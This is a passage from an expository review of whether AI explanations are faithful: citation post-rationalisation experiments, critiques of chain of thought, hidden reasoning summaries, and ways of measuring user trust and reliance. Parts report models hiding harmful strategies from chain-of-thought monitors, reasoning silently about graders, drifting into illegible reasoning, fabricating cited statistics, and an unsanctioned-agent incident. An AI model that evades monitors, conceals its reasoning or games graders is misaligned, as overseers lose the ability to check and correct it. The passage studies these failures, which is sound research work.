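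Most of OpenAI Deep Research's citations support the claims they are attached to, but more than half of its claims have no adequate citation. The leading system, Ai2 ScholarQA, follows a fixed procedure built for scientific questions, so its score does not predict performance on general web research.

Training clearly helps. Before training, DeepRubric-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, had a precision of 53.7% and a recall of 40.3%. Fine-tuning on about 200 worked examples raised these to 83.9% and 61.4%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward that included citation quality, produced the rest of the gain. The citation part of that reward depends on whether the cited sources support the claims, so the model could earn it without having relied on those sources.

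Some benchmarks compare a model's citations with a list of approved sources instead of checking directly whether they support the claim. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *One Fact, Many Places* how this penalises good citations. In 28% of the questions they examined from one such benchmark, a source that wasn't on the list was enough to establish a required fact. When they gave credit for equivalent sources, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 9th to 19th among 91 systems and a fine-tuned Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th. Small differences in rank on such a benchmark therefore mean little.

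### Where the errors enter

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Typically, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the condensed text into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced citation errors in three open-source systems to the agents that introduced them.

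They began with sentences in the final report that lacked adequate support from their citations. They compared each sentence with the material that the agent writing it had received, and looked for four errors:

- **Hallucination:** the material doesn't support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the material supports the sentence, but only through passages that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the material had citations, but the agent left them out.
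- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the citations but not enough to support the sentence.

If they found no error, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the supporting passage and repeated the comparison. They stopped when they found an error or reached the original web page.

| System | Citation recall | Share of errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
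| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

The method probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors. It works backwards and stops at the first error, so when the orchestrator makes a mistake, the method misses any earlier one behind the same sentence. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's output separately, AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%. The automated judge is also imperfect and agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

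The most reliable agents handled one document at a time. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 3.8% of the snippets it extracted from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to summarise all the results of a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the snippets instead of the researcher's notes. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations improved recall by about as much. Both gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard errors of the individual scores, which are about 4 points, so they may be due to chance.

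Condensing sources can also hide errors from an evaluator. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) had a model answer from short summaries of the retrieved documents. Citation precision was 0.86 when an entailment model compared the claims with the summaries, but 0.12 when it compared them with the source passages. No human judgements back up these figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a user who clicks a citation sees the original page, and a score based on the summaries doesn't measure whether that page supports the claim.

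### Answering first and citing afterwards

A system could score perfectly on precision and recall even if it answered entirely from memory and then attached retrieved passages that agree, as may have happened in the Berlin example. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if it is correct and the retrieved document causally affected the statement.

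They reasoned that if citations show where an answer came from, pasting a few stray words into another document shouldn't change them. They tested this on Command R+ with questions that real users had asked and that Wikipedia could answer:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenters take a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They paste it into a document that the model didn't cite for that phrase.
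3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. If the phrase reappears in the new answer, the experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

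The paper's top figure, 57%, is how often a deliberate trap worked under the conditions that suited it best. It doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, though the abstract says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken an answer from the right passage and then chosen its citation by matching words.

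There is some evidence that models choose citations separately from finding the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple factual questions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations between the two runs to find which ones led the model to add a citation. Matching names had a strong influence. When a name such as "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, an early part of the model detected the match, which made a citation more likely. The activations where the model produced the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss would expect if the citation depended on how the model found the answer.

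When researchers amplified the parts of a small model involved in citing, over 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the answers. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. The result is suggestive, but they tested only one model on short questions, and it may not carry over to a system writing a long report.

### A controlled reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one case, they asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

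They added a control, which is the same prompt without the planted words:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{not planted})$$

In their main condition, they planted words in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, so the control rate has to be zero.

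The control also matters in the conditions where Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model already cited for a different sentence. Planting the words made the model cite these passages less often. Counting any later citation of the passage, the rate was 79% to 90%, compared with 100% in the control, where it was that high because they had picked passages the model cited. Without the control, the 79% to 90% rate would look alarming.

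These are the results for the main condition:

| Questions | Source of passages | Citations that moved to the planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but pooling all three Wikipedia sets gives 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. They acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explained the result.

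They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding right answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. Across the four sets of questions, the agents' rates differed from the original's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was a 3-point increase for one agent, R-Search, on RAGTruth. The study could detect a change of about 7 points but might have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search, so they may cite differently when they find their own sources. The result still makes sense, because these rewards don't penalise a model for citing the wrong passage.

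### Why 57% became 14%

Both figures come from Natural Questions, and in both cases the experimenters planted words in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. The control rate is zero in this condition, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the new control can't explain the difference between the figures.

Part of the difference comes from which cases the researchers counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only second answers that repeated the original phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If Wallat and colleagues had counted all the remaining cases as failures to cite the altered document, their 57% would have fallen to between 36% and 40%, still well above Khan and Bhuyan's 14%.

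The citation format may explain much of the remaining difference between the two results. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered document in addition to the original source. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage could be cited only in place of the original. The two studies also used models of different sizes (104 billion and 7 billion parameters), chose their phrases differently and ranked the passages by different methods. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and until someone does, neither number is a good estimate of how often AI systems in general cite unfaithfully.

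### Changing the facts in the documents

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether an answer came from memory. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that date. But when they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it gave the original date, 1037, and still cited the passages.

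The share of claims that came from memory rather than the passages ranged from 1.2% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

The rates depend on the details of the test. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original date there. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was also lower when the false date was two to five years off (4.6%) than when it was more than a century off (16.3%). Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the test partly measures resistance to bad evidence.

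Most retrieved documents agree with what the model remembers, but the test only shows which source the model follows when the two conflict. Memory could play a larger part in ordinary answers than these percentages suggest.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify claims made from memory using entailment models, which did no better than chance. They argue that checking support can never reveal post-rationalisation, because the model picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary citations, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because they had removed the original value from the passages. The cited passage therefore conflicted with the claim, and a competent checker should have detected the conflict. The experiment does show that these entailment models are bad at detecting a wrong date, which is a reason to doubt automated scores for citation correctness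 as well.

### Deleting a passage

The removal test is simpler. An experimenter deletes a passage and checks whether the answer changes or becomes less likely. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the standard score for passage $i$, where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question and $C$ the full set of passages:

$$\text{score}_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{i\})$$

If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the probability doesn't change, the score is zero, which suggests that the model didn't use the passage.

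That conclusion can be wrong when two passages contain the same fact. Deleting either one leaves the other, so both score zero even if the model needed at least one of them. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. In one report, a chart, the text beside it, and another chart and sentence 27 pages later all state that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The researchers first hid the location that the benchmark listed as the source, then hid every location where they had found the answer. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not the second. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect is large.

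When a document states the same fact in several places, researchers can hide one of them to test whether the model needed that passage, or all of them to test whether it depended on the document for that fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model used, so neither can establish that a particular citation is faithful.

A model's own knowledge can have the same effect as a second copy of a source. If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, deleting the document that confirms it won't change the answer, whether or not the model used the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that treats passages with low removal scores as mainly covered by the model's own knowledge. Under this rule, a fact that the model read in two passages could be counted as one it remembered, because deleting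 either passage leaves the fact in the other.

Abbas and colleagues found that removal scores were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing whether a claim came from memory or the passages. Replacing a fact in a passage is more informative because the model has to choose between two answers, but it creates a conflict that most real documents don't contain.

### Does an unfaithful but correct citation harm the reader?

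There is a good case that it doesn't matter whether the model used the source it cites, because a source is equally good evidence whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards. People also often recall a fact and then look up a reference for it. Abbas and colleagues distinguish corroborative citations, which support a claim, from contributive ones, which helped to produce it. A reader who only wants to check a fact needs a corroborative citation.

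Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage that didn't produce the claim lacks "confirmatory power". Their worry is serious when sources disagree, though it goes too far for a simple fact in a reliable source. Suppose a system retrieves five medical guidelines but gives a dose it learned in training, which only one of them recommends, and cites that one. The citation supports the claim, but a reader who checks it won't learn that the other four guidelines recommend something different. A system that had worked from all five might have mentioned the disagreement.

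Readers may also rely on the system to keep up with changes in its documents. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a chatbot that answers from memory may still give 30 days and cite the new policy. Before the change, its citation was correct, and readers could not have told from it that the chatbot was answering from memory. The experiments with false dates imitate this situation, and some models repeated the old value in more than a tenth of cases.

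van Dort and Heuss are most concerned about people who can't judge the sources themselves, such as a patient who asks about drug interactions. These readers may take a citation as a sign that the system worked from the document. If it didn't, they have lost the assurance they were relying on, even if the answer happens to be right.

Unfaithful citations do little harm to someone checking a settled fact, but more to someone who can't read the source or doesn't know what the other sources contain. Products can't yet warn readers which citations are unfaithful. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's confidence in a disputed value with and without the documents, but at best 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory. The detector mostly picks up whether a fact was already in the model's memory, and the model may still have taken that fact from the documents.

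## What each kind of explanation makes transparent

A reader can check a chain of thought by redoing its steps, and a citation by opening the page it points to. These checks don't require access to the model, but they also don't show how the model reached its answer.

| | Chain of thought | Evidence-grounded explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What readers take it to show | How the model worked out the answer | Where the answer came from |
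| What a reader can check without the model | Whether each step follows from the earlier ones and leads to the answer | Whether the source exists, is reliable and supports the claim |
| What stays hidden | Influences missing from the text, and whether the answer depended on the text | Whether the model used the source, and which documents it found but didn't cite |
| Where it helps most | Arithmetic, proofs, code | Dates, rules, prices, research findings |

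Valid steps can start from a false premise, and an accurate citation can point to a bad source.

### A calculation

Anthropic's documentation includes an example in which a user asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The reasoning summary applies Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then keeps dividing the last divisor by the last remainder until nothing is left over:

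$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147$$

$$462 = 3 \times 147 + 21$$

$$147 = 7 \times 21 + 0$$

The last remainder before zero is 21, which is the answer. A reader can check all three lines by hand. If the second line gave a remainder of 31, the reader would find the error there, because 3 × 147 + 31 is 472, not 462. The reader can also check the answer without the steps. Dividing the two numbers by 21 gives 51 and 22, which have no common factor, so 21 must be right.

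A citation adds little here, because a system could correctly cite an encyclopedia article on Euclid's algorithm and still get the arithmetic wrong. The article would reassure someone who had never seen the method, but it probably wouldn't mention 1071 and 462.

The steps don't show how the model found the answer. It may have recognised both numbers as multiples of 21 and written the algorithm out afterwards.

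### A matter of fact

If a resident asks a chatbot which day their town collects glass for recycling, reasoning alone can't settle the answer. The chatbot's chain of thought might give Tuesday as the likely day because two neighbouring towns collect then and small towns often share lorries. Every step is sensible, but the town may collect on Fridays. The chain would be most useful to the resident if it showed them that the answer is a guess.

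A model's reasoning explains even less when the answer is a fact the model learned in training. In OpenAI's example of a reasoning summary, the only reason given for Paris being the capital of France is that it is "a well-known fact".

The resident can settle the question about glass by following the link to the council's timetable, and only has to confirm that the page covers the right town and the current year.

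### Sound citations, missing documents

Some questions need both kinds of explanation. Suppose a user asks a search agent whether a food supplement shortens colds. The agent finds three trials that report shorter colds and five that report no difference. It answers that trials have found a benefit, and accurately cites only the three favourable ones. A user who opens every link will find no error, and citation precision and recall are both 1, because neither score counts documents that the answer leaves out.

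The chain of thought might show why the agent left out the other five trials. The reason might be good, such as that they used a much lower dose, or bad, such as that the user seems to be hoping for good news. The chain might also include no reason. In experiments by Gema, Rajani and colleagues, the chain of thought was less likely to show that a model had followed a cue when the cue came through a tool, so a user can't assume that it will show what the agent did with its search results.

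Other omissions can't appear in the chain because the language model didn't choose what to leave out. In Wallat and colleagues' pipeline, the language model received only five of the 30 retrieved chunks of text, so it couldn't have explained the absence of the other 25.

A search log would fill part of this gap. Software can record each query, the documents it returned and the ones that reached the model, so the log doesn't depend on the model's own account. Comparing the log with the citations would reveal the five missing trials. The user would still need the chain of thought to learn why they were left out, and the trials themselves to judge whether the reason was good. Even a complete log can't list a study that no query found. If the agent searched only for evidence that the supplement works, someone would have to run a new search to find what it missed.

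### Evidence for each step

A system can combine the two kinds of explanation by attaching evidence to each step of the reasoning instead of to the finished answer. Barez and colleagues suggest interfaces that let users expand a justification for each step or see how confident the system is in it. A factual step could come with a quoted passage, a calculation with a program's output, and an inference with the numbers of the steps it relies on.

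Suppose a tenant asks whether a rent increase is lawful:

1. City law limits yearly increases to 5% (quotes the ordinance).
2. The rent will rise from $1,200 to $1,290 (quotes the landlord's letter).
3. That is an increase of 7.5% (calculator output).
4. The increase is above the limit, so it is unlawful (from steps 1 and 3).

The tenant can check each line separately and easily locate a mistake. This matters more in longer chains, where small error rates add up. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A system could therefore get most individual steps right and still often reach its conclusion through a faulty one.

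But suppose the ordinance exempts buildings finished after 2010, and the tenant's building dates from 2015. Every quotation and calculation would still be correct, but the conclusion would be wrong. The tenant can't find the exemption by following the links, because none of the steps refers to it. Evidence for each step helps readers check the stated argument, but it doesn't help them notice omissions.

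The format also does not show that the model used the evidence, because the model may have added the passages after reaching its conclusion. But it makes this easier to test, because an experimenter could change the limit in the ordinance to 8% and check whether the first step and the conclusion change too.

Barez and colleagues also discuss having a second model check each step. They warn that the checker has to be as knowledgeable as the model it checks, and that a weak one could approve a flawed chain and make people trust it more than they should.

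### The case against treating chains of thought as explanations

Barez and colleagues, the best-known critics of relying on reasoning text, worry most about its use where mistakes are dangerous. In their count of 1,000 papers, 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems and 16 of the 42 on medicine treated the chain of thought as a way of interpreting a model. One of the four papers on law did the same, but four is too few to mean anything. These counts cover what researchers wrote, so they don't show that doctors or engineers rely on chains of thought in practice.

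The paper gives a hypothetical example of the danger. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text then look for the wrong fault.

The paper's argument that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability has several premises, and critics can dispute each one separately.

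**A trustworthy explanation must be sound, causally relevant and complete.** Soundness means the steps are correct by the standards of the subject. Causal relevance means the answer depends on the steps, so replacing one with its opposite should change the answer. Completeness means the explanation discloses everything relevant that influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it has all three properties.

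This definition is wider than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which keeps faithfulness separate from correctness. The earlier multiplication of 17 by 24, which has an error in one step, would fail the soundness test even though the text shows how the model got the wrong total. Soundness is a good requirement for believing an answer, but a poor test of whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached it.

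**Current chains often fail to meet this standard.** The paper describes a model working out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model wrongly gives the third side as 16, then adds 13 instead without comment and gets the correct total of 30. The written steps give 33, so the correction must have happened outside the text. In another version, a hint in the prompt gives the perimeter incorrectly as 32, and the model may copy that figure without mentioning the hint.

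Zaman and Srivastava's reply that many such chains are incomplete rather than false holds for the hint, but not for the triangle's third side, where the text gives a number that the model didn't use. The paper is less careful with some of its other evidence. It presents a 36% figure from Turpin and colleagues' experiments once as the share of answers that changed and once as a fall in accuracy, which are different measures.

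Training also greatly affects how often chains fail. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning. Barez and colleagues emphasise the 41% of cases in which R1 still didn't mention the hint, though a defender would emphasise the improvement.

More recent evidence supports the critics on completeness. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers who examined Mythos 5's internal activations found cases where it stopped a task early for reasons it didn't mention, such as a limited token budget. They also found that it sometimes reasoned about how a grader would score it, but almost never put this into words.

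The paper argues that these failures arise because a transformer computes in parallel, so a chain of thought can describe at most one of several routes to the answer. When asked for the square root of 144, for example, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run a procedure for finding roots and match the question to similar ones. Deleting one written step may then leave the answer unchanged, because another route still leads to 12.

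This premise is weaker than it looks. Barez and colleagues state that a complete explanation need not match the internal computation one-to-one. By their own standard, text that simplifies a parallel process fails only if it leaves out something important. Redundancy also makes their test of causal relevance unreliable, because a step that the model used can fail it. Much of the direct evidence for parallel routes comes from a small model, Llama 2 7B, and the paper acknowledges that it may not carry over to larger ones.

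Defenders of reasoning text also point out that on hard problems the text can be part of the computation. Barez and colleagues discuss this view and accept that it is a reason to judge faithfulness task by task. But this defence weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra can.

Readers can't tell which chains of thought show what the model really did, because a coherent chain may be invented and a clumsy one may be accurate. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, since it requires only that some chains are misleading, not that most are.

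The main reply comes from research on oversight, which finds that monitors that read chains of thought catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions, and that explanations help other models predict a model's answers. Davies and Bearman add a real case, the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident, which they call arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the company's judgement of its own system, but it fits the experimental results. However, a monitor can be useful because it is right more often across thousands of cases, whereas a patient reading the reasoning behind a single diagnosis cannot tell whether that reasoning is misleading.

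A chain of thought is therefore not sufficient, and neither is a citation, since even a correct citation may have played no part in the answer.

The paper offers much less support for its claim that a chain of thought is not necessary. That claim depends on there being other ways to interpret a model, such as activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs and measures the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such tools need a lot of computing power, may not work on larger models and can be hard even for experts to interpret. People outside the company can't use them on a model whose weights are secret. Most readers therefore have no practical alternative to the chain of thought.

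Evidence can be worth having without being necessary or sufficient. Smoke is neither necessary nor sufficient for fire, but people are right to investigate it. This is compatible with the paper's practical advice that people keep using chains of thought to communicate but verify them before treating them as explanations of the model.

### Why companies show summaries

Most of this argument concerns raw chains of thought, which users of the leading commercial models rarely see. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1-preview, an early reasoning model whose raw reasoning the company kept hidden. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's reasons as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Willison, a software developer who was unhappy with the decision, took "competitive advantage"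 to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the raw reasoning.

Google later also replaced raw reasoning with summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, who called the change "purely cosmetic". He argued that hiding the long text made the Gemini app cleaner and that very few of its users read it. The complaints came from developers, who had used the raw text to debug their applications. Google's current documentation, *Gemini thinking*, describes the summaries as optional, with only the final output returned by default.

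Anthropic moved in the same direction more gradually. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to the AWS page *Differences in thinking across model versions*. The next generation, Claude 4, returned summaries, but at first this affected few users. A forum discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that only around 5% of Claude 4's thought processes were long enough to need summarising. Anthropic now withholds all raw reasoning text and says this is to prevent misuse. Customers still pay for all the reasoning tokens, including those they can't read. Several recent models may also refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer when asked.

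The monitoring argument is the least obvious of these reasons. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training rewarded a model for reasoning text that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to follow a harmful strategy. A developer that wants honest reasoning text therefore has to avoid training it to look good, and will sometimes get text it would be embarrassed to publish. Hiding the text lets the developer keep using it to monitor the model, but users can't read it.

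This doesn't quite justify secrecy, because a company could show users raw reasoning without training the model on their reactions. The risks of copying and of exposing dangerous information are more direct reasons. Davies and Bearman accept both as legitimate, and propose giving raw chains to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers and embedded evaluators. The nonprofit evaluator METR has already received raw chains from the developers in its pilot risk assessment.

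How much a user loses by reading a summary instead of the original depends on what the user wants to know. The summary of Euclid's algorithm contains all three divisions, so a user can still check the answer just as well. A user who wants to know what influenced the model's answer loses much more, because the summary may leave out the one sentence that mentions a hint or explains why the model dropped a contrary study.

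### Reasoning text that is harder to read

Raw reasoning can be hard to follow even for people who can see it. Ronacher, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that the reasoning of open-weight models can be long and confusing, and considers this a good reason to keep it separate from what users normally see.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models. It tends to be clipped and full of jargon, and rarely, a passage is almost completely illegible. The worst examples came from training, during long work on a card puzzle. The reasoning began in ordinary language and drifted into strings of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skull emojis, with an occasional German swear word. It typically returned to normal prose shortly before the model called a tool or replied to a person, so someone who read only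 the reply would have seen no sign of the change.

Illegible text isn't necessarily deceptive. Anthropic found little sign of deception in its review of the training data, and Mythos 5 was generally worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. The shorthand may even have accurately recorded the model's work on the puzzle, but people can't use it to check that work if they can't read it.

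Other developers have faced the same problem. Davies and Bearman describe how an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the agents' reasoning. They propose that developers publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), assigned by a language model calibrated against human ratings. Google DeepMind already reports something similar. It describes the reasoning text of Gemini 4 Argon as legible, though it considers the model harder to monitor than earlier ones.

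The denser a model's reasoning is, the more users need a summary of it and the less sure they can be that the summary is accurate. A model summarising clear prose mostly has to choose what to keep, but if the reasoning is in private shorthand, it also has to work out what the shorthand meant. The summary may read smoothly even if the summarising model misunderstood the reasoning, and users who can't see the original can't tell whether it did.

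## Trust, reliance and calibration, and how they are measured

Most people who see a chain of thought or a citation don't check it fully, but they still have to decide whether to accept the answer. An explanation helps them if it leads them to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, or to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Researchers have measured this in many ways, and an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

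### Trust and reliance

The standard definitions come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or acting on a chatbot's answer. Trustworthiness is how capable the system actually is of doing what the person needs.

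Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Lee and See give examples of both with older machines. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

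Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Another client might trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. Similarly, a lawyer an hour from a deadline may use a chatbot's summary despite doubting it.

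People who trust automation can still monitor it carefully. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust on a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it). A chain of thought seems to give information about process, while a citation lets a reader check performance on a single answer. If the chain of thought is unfaithful, a reader may trust the system the right amount for the wrong reason and misjudge where it is likely to fail.

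### Calibration and discrimination

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in answers and how often those answers are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for a model's confidence in its own answers, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong. Calibration and discrimination are only weakly correlated for many of the confidence scores tested on models.

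Suppose a chatbot answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. Ana gives every answer a 75% chance of being right. She is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which answers to reject. Ben gives every right answer a 60% chance and every wrong one a 50% chance. He is badly calibrated, because the answers he rates at 60% are always right and those he rates at 50% are always wrong. But he discriminates perfectly between right and wrong answers, so he could avoid every error by rejecting those he rates at 50%.

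To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by the confidence people state. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Ana's error is 0, and Ben's is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.425. AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Ben scores 1. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies both measures to people's confidence in a model's answers and compares the results with those for the model's own confidence.

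### Ratings and what they miss

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the AI. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Researchers can't tell from an overall rating like this whether trust is calibrated, because 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. They need participants to estimate the probability that the AI is correct, or at least to judge each answer separately.

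Ratings also predict behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

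Researchers can use chat logs to study users' behaviour without surveying them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classify a user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. But the logs don't record clicks on sources, so a user who opened the source, confirmed the claim and moved on counts as accepting the answer, as does one who never looked. Biswas and Lin therefore treat these labels as records of visible acts, not as evidence of private trust.

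### Counting accepted answers

An experimenter who knows which answers are right can count how many right and wrong answers people accept. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot yes-or-no questions about tax, and she accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Her underreliance rate is 20%, the share of right answers she rejects, and her overreliance rate is 50%, the share of wrong answers she accepts.

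Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a different measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Despite its name, it measures people's judgements of answers and not their attitude to the system. If the system is right with probability $a$, and a person accepts a share $h$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, then

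$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)f}{ah + (1-a)f}$$

The table shows what happens if the bookkeeper's two acceptance rates stay the same while the chatbot's accuracy changes.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Right answers accepted, per 100 questions | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions | False trust | Her judgements that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 25 | 38% | 65% |
| 80% | 64 | 10 | 14% | 74% |
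| 95% | 76 | 2.5 | 3% | 78.5% |

When the system is more accurate, the user's false trust falls from 38% to 3%, although she is no better at spotting errors. Palod and colleagues therefore fixed accuracy at 50% in their experiment, since with a nearly perfect system false trust would be rare and every kind of explanation would seem to work. The lower accuracy makes differences between explanations easier to see, but the resulting percentages don't estimate how often people accept errors from a more accurate product.

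In practice, her acceptance rates would probably change too. She might accept more answers as she learned that the chatbot was reliable, and a very good system's few errors may be harder to spot.

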